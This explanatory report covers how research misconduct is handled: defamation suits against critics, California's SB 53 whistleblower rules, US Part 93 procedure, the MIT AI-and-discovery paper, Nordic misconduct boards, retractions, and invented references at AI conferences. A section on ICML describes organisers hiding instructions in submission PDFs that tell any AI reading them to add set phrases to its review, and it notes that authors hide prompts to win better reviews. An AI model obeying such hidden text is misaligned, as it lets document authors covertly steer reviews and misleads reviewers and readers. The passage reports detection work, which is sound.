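Critics sued for defamation in the US usually win if they can afford to fight. *Defamation Claims Arising from Research Misconduct Cases* (Jaffe, Caron and colleagues, 2025) reviews nine US suits against critics, universities, journals and a newspaper, eight of which the defendants had won. The cases were chosen to illustrate legal trends, so they don't give a reliable success rate, and they leave out critics who withdrew or kept quiet after a lawyer's letter. David Sanders, who had accused the cancer researcher Carlo Croce of misconduct, needed almost four years to win.

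Truth is a complete defence in the United States, and so is opinion. The American Civil Liberties Union argued in *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023) that the law protects statements of opinion as long as speakers share the facts behind them. For a critic of a benchmark score, that would mean publishing the rerun's code and outputs along with the conclusion. In Sanders's case, the appeals court treated even his statement that Croce was "knowingly" engaging in fraud as an imprecise value judgment, and therefore protected opinion. But the Lausanne court convicted Pirelli for alleging fraud, so a critic whose work can be read abroad shouldn't rely on the American rule.

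Courts are less predictable about who is a public figure. One court decided that Croce, with more than 400 publications, was not, so he had to show only negligence. Another decided that the Stanford engineer Mark Jacobson was a public figure, partly because he had written books and appeared on a television talk show. Jacobson had sued over a paper criticising his methods, and lost under a law that lets courts quickly dismiss suits meant to silence critics. Only some states have such laws.

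Anonymity also offers some protection. On PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, anonymous users questioned a cancer researcher's data. He sued for defamation, but a Michigan court refused to make the site identify them because his claim was too weak.

In the one case the accused won, University of Utah professor Edward Dudek had alleged that his doctoral student Christina Rossi falsified data in her dissertation. The court found that Dudek had access to her data but produced no evidence and apparently never looked for any. He had also repeated the allegation to members of his laboratory and to his daughter. He lost the legal privilege that normally protects complainants, and a jury awarded Rossi $160,000.

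### Staff at AI companies

Employees are often the only people who know that a score or safety claim is false, and raising it internally can be risky. Satrajit Chatterjee, for example, sued Google after losing his job there in a dispute over its chip-design paper. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's text is in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

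SB 53's protections apply to a "covered employee", who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees may disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers, which include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

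The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who reported monthly on the investigation, and share reports quarterly with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Good-faith belief is enough to use this channel.

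An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that their report contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

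The law would give little protection to an engineer who reports seeing a colleague change a coding score from 62 to 81. SB 53 may not apply, because the engineer may not work on safety incidents and an inflated coding score does not usually misstate a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in any role, but the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the false score broke some law. A tester who reports seeing someone alter the results of a bioweapons evaluation has a much stronger claim to protection under SB 53.

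According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments made to address opponents' concerns removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions. This is a serious gap wherever companies use outside contractors to test their models, because those contractors may see the raw results without having an employee's protection.

### Confidentiality agreements and federal proposals

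A non-disparagement agreement forbids someone to criticise a company, and a confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal its information. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not use either to stop a covered employee from making the reports described above. The law doesn't ban these agreements altogether, so they could still deter an employee from telling a journalist or publishing the evidence. The definition of a covered employee also doesn't mention former staff, who may be the most willing to talk.

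The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report dangers to public safety, public health or national security, or violations of federal law related to AI. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any one senator can block, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their plans for AI are not yet clear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

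Congress could also weaken California's law. A draft bill released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It is uncertain whether the bill would block SB 53's employment provisions. Obernolte also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill.

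### The accused person's interests

Respondents have good reasons to want confidentiality. An allegation can damage a career before anyone has examined the evidence, and some allegations are wrong or malicious. Jaffe and colleagues see a growing number that seem motivated by political goals rather than concern for research.

Federal health rules allow the names of respondents, complainants and witnesses to be disclosed only to people who "need to know" until the institution makes its final determination. The 2024 revision added witnesses because being named can discourage them from taking part and lead to retaliation, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The revision also listed journals, publishers and co-authors among those who may need to know. Cohen Seglias' *New HHS Research Misconduct Rules Bring Seismic Changes* argues that institutions should make such outsiders agree not to pass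 on the respondent's name, since some respondents are wrongly accused and the research may prove reliable.

Confidentiality may leave readers relying on a false result for years. One way to reduce this harm is to separate the question of whether a number is right from the question of who is to blame. The Office of Research Integrity says that while a case is still open, institutions may acknowledge that published data may be unreliable, and that they may correct the record even if they never find out who falsified the data. A conference could similarly announce that nobody has reproduced the score of 81 percent, without accusing anyone. This protects authors only partly, because readers of a notice about a two-author paper have few people to suspect.

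There is a strong case for protecting anyone who reports in good faith to a body that keeps names confidential and must investigate, because a mistaken report there does limited harm. Public accusations can do far more damage, so it is reasonable to expect the accuser to show evidence. But outsiders who suspect misconduct in results that AI companies fund and publish themselves often have no such body to go to.

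## How a university investigates, and the case for an outside board

When someone accuses a US university researcher of faking a result, the university usually investigates the case itself. If the Public Health Service supported the research, the university must follow Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the revised health rule that has applied in full since 1 January 2026. NSF, which is more likely to fund AI research, has a separate rule, but Part 93 shows clearly how a case should run from complaint to appeal.

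### The procedure under Part 93

eCFR's *Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions* lists the university's duties. eCFR's *Subpart D—Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* covers what happens when the case reaches the Office of Research Integrity (ORI).

| Stage | Test | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Does the allegation fit the definition of misconduct, concern research the rule covers, and give enough credible detail to identify potential evidence? | "Promptly", with no fixed number of days |
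| Inquiry | Is there a reasonable basis for treating the allegation as misconduct in covered research, and does the early evidence suggest it may have substance? | 90 days, or longer if the report documents why |
| Investigation | Is it more likely than not that the respondent committed misconduct intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, in a significant departure from accepted practice? | Starts within 30 days of the decision to investigate and ends within 180 days of starting, unless ORI grants an extension |
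| University's decision | Does the official who decides for the university find misconduct? | Within the same 180 days |
| Appeal within the university | Set by the university | None |
| ORI review | Was the university's process timely, fair and thorough enough to support its conclusion? | None |
| Appeal against an ORI finding | An administrative law judge reviews the written record | The respondent has 30 days to contest the finding |

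Suppose the group that changed its coding score from 62 to 81 percent had been working on a National Institutes of Health grant. If the complaint passed the assessment, the university's research integrity officer would have to secure the grading log and related files, if possible before the group learned of the complaint. The officer could secure copies instead of the originals if they were about as useful as evidence. A copy of the grading log would need to include its timestamps and earlier versions, because the final file alone would not show whether anyone had edited it. The university would have to keep everything it secured for seven years after the case ended.

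The inquiry is only a first review of the evidence. One official can conduct it without a committee or any interviews. It cannot end in a finding of misconduct, but it can end the case. HHS had proposed to bar universities from deciding at this stage that a false result was an honest error, but dropped this after commenters said it would be unfair to both respondents and institutions. HHS also extended the deadline for the inquiry from 60 days to 90. The respondent can comment on the inquiry report, but the university does not have to tell the complainant how the inquiry ended.

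In the investigation, the university must interview the respondent, the complainant and anyone else it can reasonably identify as having relevant information. It must record and transcribe every interview. Respondents may not sit in on the witnesses' interviews, but they receive the transcripts. For the altered score, the committee would ask who could edit the log, who ran the grading script and who first reported the figure of 81. The university must also pursue evidence of further misconduct, so the altered log could lead it to examine the group's other papers.

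The respondent then has 30 days to comment on a draft report, with access to the evidence behind it. If the committee recommends a finding of misconduct, it must identify in its final report who committed it, what kind it was and whether the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The committee must also state whether any publications need correction or retraction.

A university that wants to close a case because the respondent has confessed or agreed to a settlement must tell ORI first. The confession must be in writing and specify which records the misconduct affected, and the university must explain how it knows that nothing else was involved. ORI can still order the university to finish the investigation. These rules make it harder for a university to let someone resign quietly after admitting to one bad paper out of several.

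The deadlines allow 300 days from the start of the inquiry to the end of the investigation, not counting extensions. An appeal within the university can then add any amount of time. HHS proposed a 120-day limit on these appeals but removed it after commenters argued that appeals were an internal university matter.

### What changed in 2026

Universities must now send ORI the full institutional record of an investigation, including the interview transcripts, an inventory of the evidence, any forensic analyses, the respondent's comments and the record of any appeal. ORI can use this record to check whether a committee overlooked a witness or a file, which a summary of the committee's conclusions might not reveal. ORI can send the record back for more work or gather its own evidence. It must let the respondent submit information and meet its staff before making a finding.

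The new definitions of the three mental states give every committee the same standard. Under them, a committee could not find the supervisor in the coding case reckless just because a more careful person would have opened the log.

The narrower rule on missing records makes some cases harder to prove. If the group says it deleted the grading log months before anyone complained, the university would need other evidence, such as a backup that shows 62 percent.

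### MIT and the paper on AI and scientific discovery

MIT's handling of a well-known paper in 2025 shows how little the public may learn from a university's review, even a quick one. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) alone. He described an experiment in which a large US company randomised the introduction of an AI tool for discovering materials among 1,018 scientists. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, and that the top researchers nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little. A witness cited the paper in testimony to Congress before any journal had published it.

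The first known doubts came from outside economics. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (*Wall Street Journal*, November 2025) that the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote on 5 January 2025 to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who had championed the paper. Elkan knew of only two US materials companies that employed so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a valuable tool secret.

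On 31 January Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, about the web address corningresearch.com, whose owner could send emails that seemed to come from the company. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Acemoglu and Autor took the case to MIT's Committee on Discipline in February. Corning and 3M later told the *Journal* that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with Toner-Rodgers.

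The work itself also contained warning signs. An April 2024 draft put the scientists in 421 teams and a September draft put them in 221, though a new way of counting teams could explain the difference. In The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blogger with a background in materials science pointed out that almost every measure gave a clear, statistically significant result, when a trial on such a complex subject should be more ambiguous. Toner-Rodgers also used a single scale to rate how far new materials differed from known ones, without explaining how it could cover structures as different as metal alloys and polymers.

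The blogger wrote this on the day MIT disowned the paper, and admitted not having read it when it first came out. Such oddities are a good reason to ask for the data, but they cannot show that the data never existed. The registered web address and the companies' denials are much stronger evidence.

In *Assuring an accurate research record*, published on 16 May 2025, MIT declared that it "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It had told the author to withdraw the paper from arXiv, the website where he had posted it. He did not, so MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. MIT withheld the outcome of its disciplinary review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy, and disclosed only that the author was no longer at the university. But it wrote that the statement was meant to "mitigate the effects of misconduct", which suggests that the committee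 found misconduct.

MIT's wording leaves open what Toner-Rodgers did. He told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company tried to pull out. If that is true, he was dishonest, but the results could still be accurate. If he invented the data, the whole study is fabricated. The evidence strongly suggests he invented them, although a company other than Corning or 3M could in principle have supplied them. Readers who had relied on the 44 percent figure needed to know only that it was unreliable, and MIT told them that. Other universities that might admit or employ him would also want to know what he did.

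Nothing in MIT's statement suggests that the Public Health Service paid for the study, so Part 93 probably did not apply. If the current version had applied, Elkan's doubts would probably have passed the assessment, because an official could check whether the company existed and had agreed to share its data. If the student had claimed to have the data and refused to produce them, the refusal would have counted against him. If he had said he deleted them before anyone complained, MIT would have needed other evidence, such as the forged agreement and the companies' denials.

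MIT made the case public a little over three months after it reached the university's committee, about a third of the time Part 93 allows for an inquiry and investigation. The author kept promoting the paper during the review and presented it at a materials science workshop on 5 March. Under Part 93, the case could have taken longer, but the public could have learned more. The rule limits naming people only until the university's final decision, and ORI can publish its findings, though student privacy law would still have restricted MIT.

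### The university's interest in the outcome

A university has reasons to clear its own researchers. If it finds misconduct, HHS can try to recover the grant money, and the researcher may sue, as Francesca Gino sued Harvard. If it finds none, Part 93 does not require it to publish anything.

Part 93 addresses conflicts of interest among the people who run a case, such as a committee member who has written papers with the respondent, but it does not treat the university's own stake as a conflict. ORI's review is the main safeguard, but a university sends ORI its full record only after an investigation. If the university drops a complaint at the assessment or inquiry stage, it must keep enough documentation for ORI to check the decision later. A university that wanted to suppress a case would therefore do best to end it early, when ORI is least likely to review the decision.

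Still, universities had found misconduct in at least 82 (65 percent) of the 127 cases that the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) closed in 2025 after a university had completed an investigation, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In those 82 cases, ORI decided that a separate federal finding was not warranted or that the university's own measures were enough. ORI agreed with the university that there had been no misconduct in another 43 cases, and made a finding of its own in the other two. The figures do not show how many good complaints universities had already turned away.

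They do show that the federal government rarely adds its own finding. ORI also carried over 231 cases from earlier years, more than it closed in 2025. Its capacity is uncertain. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* describes turbulence at the office during the federal job cuts early that year. In March 2025, ORI's website listed about two dozen staff, but that page has since disappeared. An HHS spokesperson told the magazine that the office is still carrying out its oversight duties.

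A university can also mishandle a case that ends in a finding of misconduct. The Scientist's *PhD Data Misuse Sparks Retractions, Ethics Probe, and Lab Fallout* describes one at the University of Melbourne, where a panel found that a researcher named Xia had committed misconduct that was "wilful and representative of an ongoing pattern". Xia remains at the university. The Australian Research Integrity Committee later found that the university had withheld the panel's report, left further allegations uninvestigated and failed to protect the interests of the complainant, Kim. Kim had to change laboratories, lost a scholarship and a job offer, and had to repay a sponsor about AU$90,000. The university has offered AU$15,000 in compensation.

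The MIT case is a weak test of whether universities can judge their own people. Toner-Rodgers was a student with no laboratory or large grants, and the two professors who had praised his paper reported it themselves. MIT risked embarrassment but little money. A university would find it harder to act against a professor whose research brings in millions of dollars, or whose AI laboratory depends on a company's computers.

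### The national boards in Sweden and Denmark

Sweden has taken this decision away from employers. According to *Country Report Sweden*, from the European Network of Research Integrity Offices (ENRIO), a law that took effect in January 2020 made a central agency, the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (Npof), responsible for investigating misconduct. The board's members have included working academics, such as Margaretha Fahlgren of Uppsala University.

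Swedish universities hand over suspected cases of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism to an outside board. The University of Borås explains in *Research misconduct investigation* that it should not investigate such a suspicion itself and is referring one researcher's case to the board. It had already examined the researcher for breaches of good scientific practice after five articles were retracted. It made the referral even though the researcher had resigned, so leaving a job does not necessarily end a case. Individuals can also report to the board, and they made 19 of the 32 reports it received in 2024.

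The board decides whether misconduct occurred and, as ENRIO notes, whether the researcher acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The employer must still deal with the consequences. Halmstad University's *Misconduct in research is handed over to the Government Disciplinary Board* (2025) concerns a professor whom the national board found guilty in April 2024 of intentionally plagiarising much of a student report. The professor lost appeals to three successive bodies. In October 2025 the vice-chancellor asked another body, which disciplines senior state officials, whether the misconduct was grounds for dismissal.

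The chair of the Danish Board on Research Misconduct must by law be a High Court judge, according to the board's annual report (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, *Årsberetning 2025*, 2026). The eight other members are professors. The board rules on misconduct and leaves questionable research practices to the universities. Aalborg University set up a committee for those cases in 2017, according to its *AAU Practice Committee Report 2025*. If the national board finds no misconduct but suspects a questionable practice, it sends the case back to the university.

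The board publishes its full decisions, including its reasoning, with the names removed. Two of its 2025 rulings concern references that AI tools had invented. In one, a researcher had submitted a journal article whose introduction contained ten AI-written passages, each citing sources that did not exist. The researcher blamed pressure and stress. The board ruled that undisclosed invented references count as fabrication and that the researcher had been at least grossly negligent. It rejected the idea that the references were peripheral, because an introduction influences how a study is designed.

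The other ruling concerned a grant application with eight invented references. Twenty partners had worked on it, and an outside consultancy had written the introduction containing the references. The accused researchers had reviewed the whole application before submission, as their internal guidelines required. The board again called the references fabrication, but cleared the researchers because it found they had not acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

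Danish law may cover some careless users of AI who could avoid a finding under Part 93 by pleading ignorance, because the Danish board considers it well known that AI tools invent answers. But the second case suggests that a researcher who relied on colleagues to write a section, and reviewed it in the normal way, has a good defence.

The board also weighs how much the misconduct mattered to the research. It found misconduct in a doctoral thesis with nine plagiarised passages, some of them in the analysis. Another thesis had 38 plagiarised passages, but the board cleared its author, mainly because the passages were in a background chapter, and sent the case back to the university. This test could be useful for AI papers, where an invented baseline score may support the main claim while a copied description of a benchmark does not.

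The board's remit might exclude some of developers' safety claims. It refused to consider a complaint that a researcher had misrepresented a clinical trial in a written statement for a court case, because the statement was not a scientific product. A complaint about a company's system card might fail for the same reason, even if the card reported experiments.

### What the finding rates can and cannot show

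Sweden's board decided 42 cases in 2024, according to Uppsala University's *Fewer research misconduct cases but recurrent patterns remain* (2025). Denmark's board made 11 decisions in 2025.

| Who decided | Year | Cases decided | Misconduct found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US universities, in cases ORI closed after an investigation | 2025 | 127 | At least 82 | At least 65% |
| Swedish board | 2024 | 42 | 11 | 26% |
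| Danish board | 2025 | 11 | 2 | 18% |

The universities look much tougher than the boards at least partly because the American cases had already passed an assessment and an inquiry, which remove weak complaints. The boards' totals include complaints that a US university would have rejected at the start. Pesquisa FAPESP's *A review of misconduct in Sweden* reports that the Swedish board completed 25 cases in its first year. The board ruled that 11 were outside its remit, found four researchers guilty and exonerated ten. Fahlgren said that several of the cases were disputes between doctoral students and their supervisors.

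The comparison therefore cannot show whether employers are too lenient. Answering that would require a study in which a university and an outside board judged the same complaints independently. The figures do make it unlikely that an outside board would produce a very large number of convictions.

### Expertise, cost, speed and due process

A small board can't have an expert in every field, and none of the Danish board's public rulings from 2025 required anyone to examine an AI system's training code. But the board can bring in outside help, and it did so in a case about whether a peer reviewer had used data from manuscripts they were reviewing.

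Universities have more specialists, but most of their officials have little practice in running investigations. The Office of Research Integrity reviewed more than 6,000 institutions' compliance records in 2025 and opened 147 cases, or about one for every 40 institutions. Its training course that August was for large institutions, where one would expect the most experience, but 18 of the integrity officers attending were new to the role or had less than a year's experience. A board that decides dozens of cases a year can learn from its mistakes much faster.

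Cost is harder to compare. A national board spares each university from running its own misconduct investigations, but the universities still have to handle everything that falls short of misconduct, and some complaints go through two sets of proceedings. The University of Copenhagen sent two cases to the national board in 2025, according to *Praksisudvalgets årsberetning 2025*, the annual report of its committee on research practice. The board returned both, and the committee had not decided either by the end of the year.

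The boards are not clearly faster either. Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Afgørelse* (2026) concerns a complaint about fabricated data that a university forwarded on 20 February 2025. The board decided it on 18 December, 301 days later, which is almost exactly the time Part 93 allows for an inquiry and investigation. Large cases take longer. In *Decision regarding research misconduct* (2024), the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct found four of 20 Swedish researchers guilty. The decision came nearly two years after March 2022, when the board's account of the case begins.

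The longest delay in these examples came in the American system, after the university had finished. According to Retraction Watch's *A university's three-year battle to retract papers with fake data* (2024), the University of Maryland completed its investigation of a researcher, Eckert, in January 2020. ORI announced its own finding, of faked data in 13 papers and two grant applications, in August 2024, so the federal process ended more than four and a half years after the university's. Readers did not have to wait for ORI in every case, because the university had written to journals about the papers in 2021. But an AI developer may replace a model several times in four and a half years, so a finding about its benchmark score would come too late for anyone choosing a model.

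Part of the delay comes from treating the accused fairly. The Halmstad professor's appeals took up much of the 18 months between the board's finding and the referral for possible dismissal, and a wrong finding could have ended a career. The board in the Danish case about fabricated data was similarly cautious. It had no files that matched the nine animals per group that the researcher had reported, but it did not find misconduct because it could not rule out that the researcher had mistakenly counted several analyses of the same animal as separate animals.

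In the United States, an accused researcher depends heavily on the fairness of the first investigation, because an administrative law judge now reviews a written record instead of hearing the evidence afresh. HHS had proposed to allow limited hearings where the facts were in real dispute, but dropped the proposal after a commenter argued that the earlier stages gave enough protection. ORI can add evidence to the record, but the university chooses the committee and conducts the original interviews. Fairness to the accused is another reason to use independent investigators, since a university under public pressure may be too quick to find misconduct.

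US universities could adopt part of the Nordic approach without a new law, because Part 93 lets them use a committee, a consortium or another person to run a case. The university's own staff, who can reach the servers fastest, could secure the logs at once, and experts from elsewhere could judge them. Using outside experts would make most sense when the respondent is a prominent professor, or when a company with a stake in the result funds the laboratory. But the university would still choose the experts, and they would never see a complaint it dismissed at the assessment stage. Complainants would therefore need a right to have an outside body review such dismissals.

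## Correcting the record and penalising authors

### Reliability and blame

When a journal or conference learns that a published result may be false, it has to decide whether readers can still rely on the paper. Blame is a separate question that depends on what the people involved knew. An editor can often judge a paper's reliability from its data and code, but rarely has the emails and interviews that would show who altered a number and why.

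*Corrections and Retractions*, a 2026 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, argues that correcting a paper and penalising its authors should be separate decisions. It says editors should review the paper themselves while the university investigates intent and culpability. Flawed research can influence health decisions, policy and later studies until someone corrects it, so readers shouldn't have to wait for a verdict on the author. The report's committee still wants editors and universities to share evidence and conclusions, because either may have facts that the other lacks.

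The committee also set benchmarks for editors. They should assess a concern within 4 weeks of learning of it. Within 12 weeks, they should have published at least an interim notice or be deciding what to do. Most cases should end within 25 weeks.

Suppose outsiders tell a journal that they reran a paper's coding test and got a score of 62 percent, not the reported 81. The editor would check by week 4 that the complaint is credible and ask the authors for the grading log. If nobody had explained the gap by week 12, the journal would publish an expression of concern. By week 25 it would normally have cleared, corrected or retracted the paper. A university that received the complaint on the same day and used all the time Part 93 allows would finish in about week 43.

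Missing data may also be grounds for retraction once someone has doubted the results, according to UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions*, which retells a report by the health news outlet STAT. Part 93 is more lenient about missing records. The difference makes sense because someone can lose a log without committing fraud, but a disputed score has little to support it without one.

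The main objection is that editors lack the capacity to work this fast. The bioethicist Lisa Rasmussen told STAT that the timelines are reasonable under the best conditions, but that editors are already overloaded with manuscripts and complaints. Their workload is a good reason to expect journals to miss the 25-week benchmark in difficult cases, but a weaker excuse for publishing nothing by week 12, because a journal can publish an expression of concern before it reaches a conclusion.

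### Why corrections take years

Journals retracted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, but they have never retracted as much as 0.22 percent of papers in a single year, according to UA.News. On average, a retraction comes almost 2.4 years after publication. Some of that time passes before anyone notices a problem, so editors are not responsible for all the delay.

Many journals follow guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, an association of editors and publishers. The guidelines suggest a correction if only a small part of a paper is invalid, and a retraction if the flaws might affect its findings and conclusions, according to STAT's *Mistakes happen in research papers. But corrections often don't* (2023). Authors therefore have an incentive to argue that a flaw is minor. The National Academies committee considers it inappropriate to resist a retraction by arguing that a flaw in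 one part leaves the overall conclusions intact, because such a flaw can cast doubt on the rest.

Even an author who asks for a correction may not get one. In 2015, readers on PubPeer questioned images in papers by the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who later became president of Stanford University. He contacted the journals, but *Cell* decided that no correction was needed. *Science* approved corrections in 2016 but never posted them, and by the time anyone asked why, it had deleted the emails under a five-year retention policy. The journals published expressions of concern only after the student journalist Theo Baker had written detailed stories about the papers and Stanford had opened an investigation in late 2022.

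*Science* retracted two of the papers in 2023, as the Los Angeles Times' *We're retracting two papers from Stanford's outgoing president* (2023) describes. Stanford's investigators found that Tessier-Lavigne had not known of the altered images when he published them, but they did not fully exonerate him. According to Scientific American's *Science Corrects Itself, Right?*, they wrote that he had promised a colleague in 2001 to correct one of the papers and had not done so. The images were unreliable whatever he knew, and readers could have been warned seven years earlier.

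Fear of being taken for a fraud also slows corrections. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, says in WPR's *More published research should be debunked and retracted, watchdogs say* that two-thirds of retractions are for something most people would call misconduct. Readers who see a retraction so have some reason to suspect the author, which is unfair to authors in the other third. *Sources of error in the retracted scientific literature* (Casadevall, Steen and Fang, 2014) examined 423 retractions with no identified misconduct and found that laboratory errors were among the most common causes. A notice that clearly states the cause would help honest authors, but an editor who publishes it within 25 weeks may not know the cause yet.

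### Invented references

Most AI researchers publish at conferences, where volunteers handle many thousands of papers in a few months. The organisers have focused their enforcement on citations of papers that don't exist, which are much easier to prove than altered scores.

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists the 100 invented references that GPTZero found in 51 papers, though it gives the number of papers as 53 in one place. Some of the references are crude, such as one to a paper by "John Doe and Jane Smith". Others combine real works, such as one with the title of a paper on predicting clicks and the authors, year and venue of a famous paper on training neural networks. At least 13 of the 100 are in a single paper.

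The conference's board defended the papers in a statement to Goldman (2026), reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. It said that the content of papers with incorrect references was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a chatbot a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The board announced no retractions or corrections in the statement. It said that it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag invented references, and that working out the implications would take much more effort.

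The board was right that a fake reference doesn't prove a benchmark score false, but it does leave readers unable to check the claim it was supposed to support. The conference could have asked all 51 sets of authors for corrections with little effort. In *machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) asks what one fake reference reveals about the quality of the rest of a paper. A single garbled title reveals very little, but thirteen invented references suggest that nobody read the bibliography and make it reasonable to ask for the experiment logs too.

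Two other conferences were much stricter. The ICLR (2026) organisers used software to compare references with bibliographic databases and the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The conference rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference and let authors appeal. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found non-existent references in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. It rejected all of these papers, while acknowledging that some authors might have made travel plans. Authors can resubmit through the normal process.

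NeurIPS (2026) has since published a handbook stating that invented citations violate its code of conduct and that authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Under its ethics code, the conference can investigate a paper even after publication, revoke its published status and inform the authors' employers and other conferences. These powers would have been enough to deal with the 51 papers. It is unclear whether NeurIPS will use them on papers it has already published.

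Journals have done even less. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) describes an audit of 500,000 science, engineering and computing papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. Their software checked 21.6 million references and classified 1,135 of them, in 619 papers, as fabricated. Two experts who reviewed a sample of 400 agreed about 86 percent of the time. Journals had retracted only two of the 619 papers by the time of the audit.

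The share of papers with fake references rose from 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. In computer science and AI, the audit found about 11 affected papers per 10,000 over the whole period, while GPTZero's count for NeurIPS works out at about 105 per 10,000. These two figures can't be compared directly, because the audit covered only references with a digital object identifier, a permanent code that publishers assign to articles, and most of the fakes on GPTZero's list don't have one.

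### ICML's hidden instructions

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) penalised authors in 2026 for what they did as reviewers. For most papers, the authors must nominate one of themselves to review other submissions. Reviewers worked under either a policy that banned AI tools or one that allowed AI to help them understand papers and polish their writing. Nobody who strongly preferred the second policy had to work under the first.

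To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers hid text in the PDF of every submission that instructed any AI model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers compiled 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review containing the right pair was very strong evidence that the reviewer had given the paper to a chatbot. A person also checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instructions and mentioned them.

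The organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1 percent of all reviews. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506, 398 were the nominated reviewers for papers of their own, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2 percent of submissions.

The organisers calculated that the probability of wrongly accusing even one reviewer was 0.0001. The 1 percent figure is a minimum because the method misses many offenders. Most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80 percent of the time in tests, but a reviewer could remove the instructions or reword the output.

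The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Atito, who calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that won't solve the bigger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that hidden prompts are feasible and that researchers overwhelmingly supported them. The organisers' choice of method is somewhat awkward because ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors from hiding instructions in their papers, although authors do so for a different purpose, to get a better review.

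A stronger objection is that the co-authors lost a paper because a colleague had broken a promise about someone else's paper, and they couldn't have checked because reviews are confidential. ICML would presumably reply that it depends on authors to supply reviewers and has few other ways to make them take the job seriously. That may justify rejecting the paper, but it doesn't make the co-authors guilty of anything. Agarwal and colleagues said explicitly that they were not judging even the reviewers' intentions.

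### arXiv's one-year ban

Researchers in computer science usually post a paper on arXiv before or during peer review. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for one year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked the output of an AI tool. His examples, which 404 Media quotes, include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note that the data in a table are only illustrative and need replacing with real numbers from the experiments.

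That last example is far more serious than a fake reference. If the author left both the remark and the numbers in place, the paper reports experimental data that a chatbot made up, which would be a reason to refer the case to the author's university.

A moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence before a ban takes effect, according to Analytics Insight, and authors can appeal. Dietterich said that after the one-year ban, authors would need a peer-reviewed venue to accept each new paper before they could post it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv will impose this condition only in some cases and will typically lift it after three such papers.

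Co-authors usually share the penalty, provided they agreed to be on the paper. Sigurðsson said arXiv would make an exception for collaborations of thousands and let them identify and punish the member responsible. This is practical, but it means a student who contributed one experiment to a four-author paper has less protection than a physicist in a huge collaboration.

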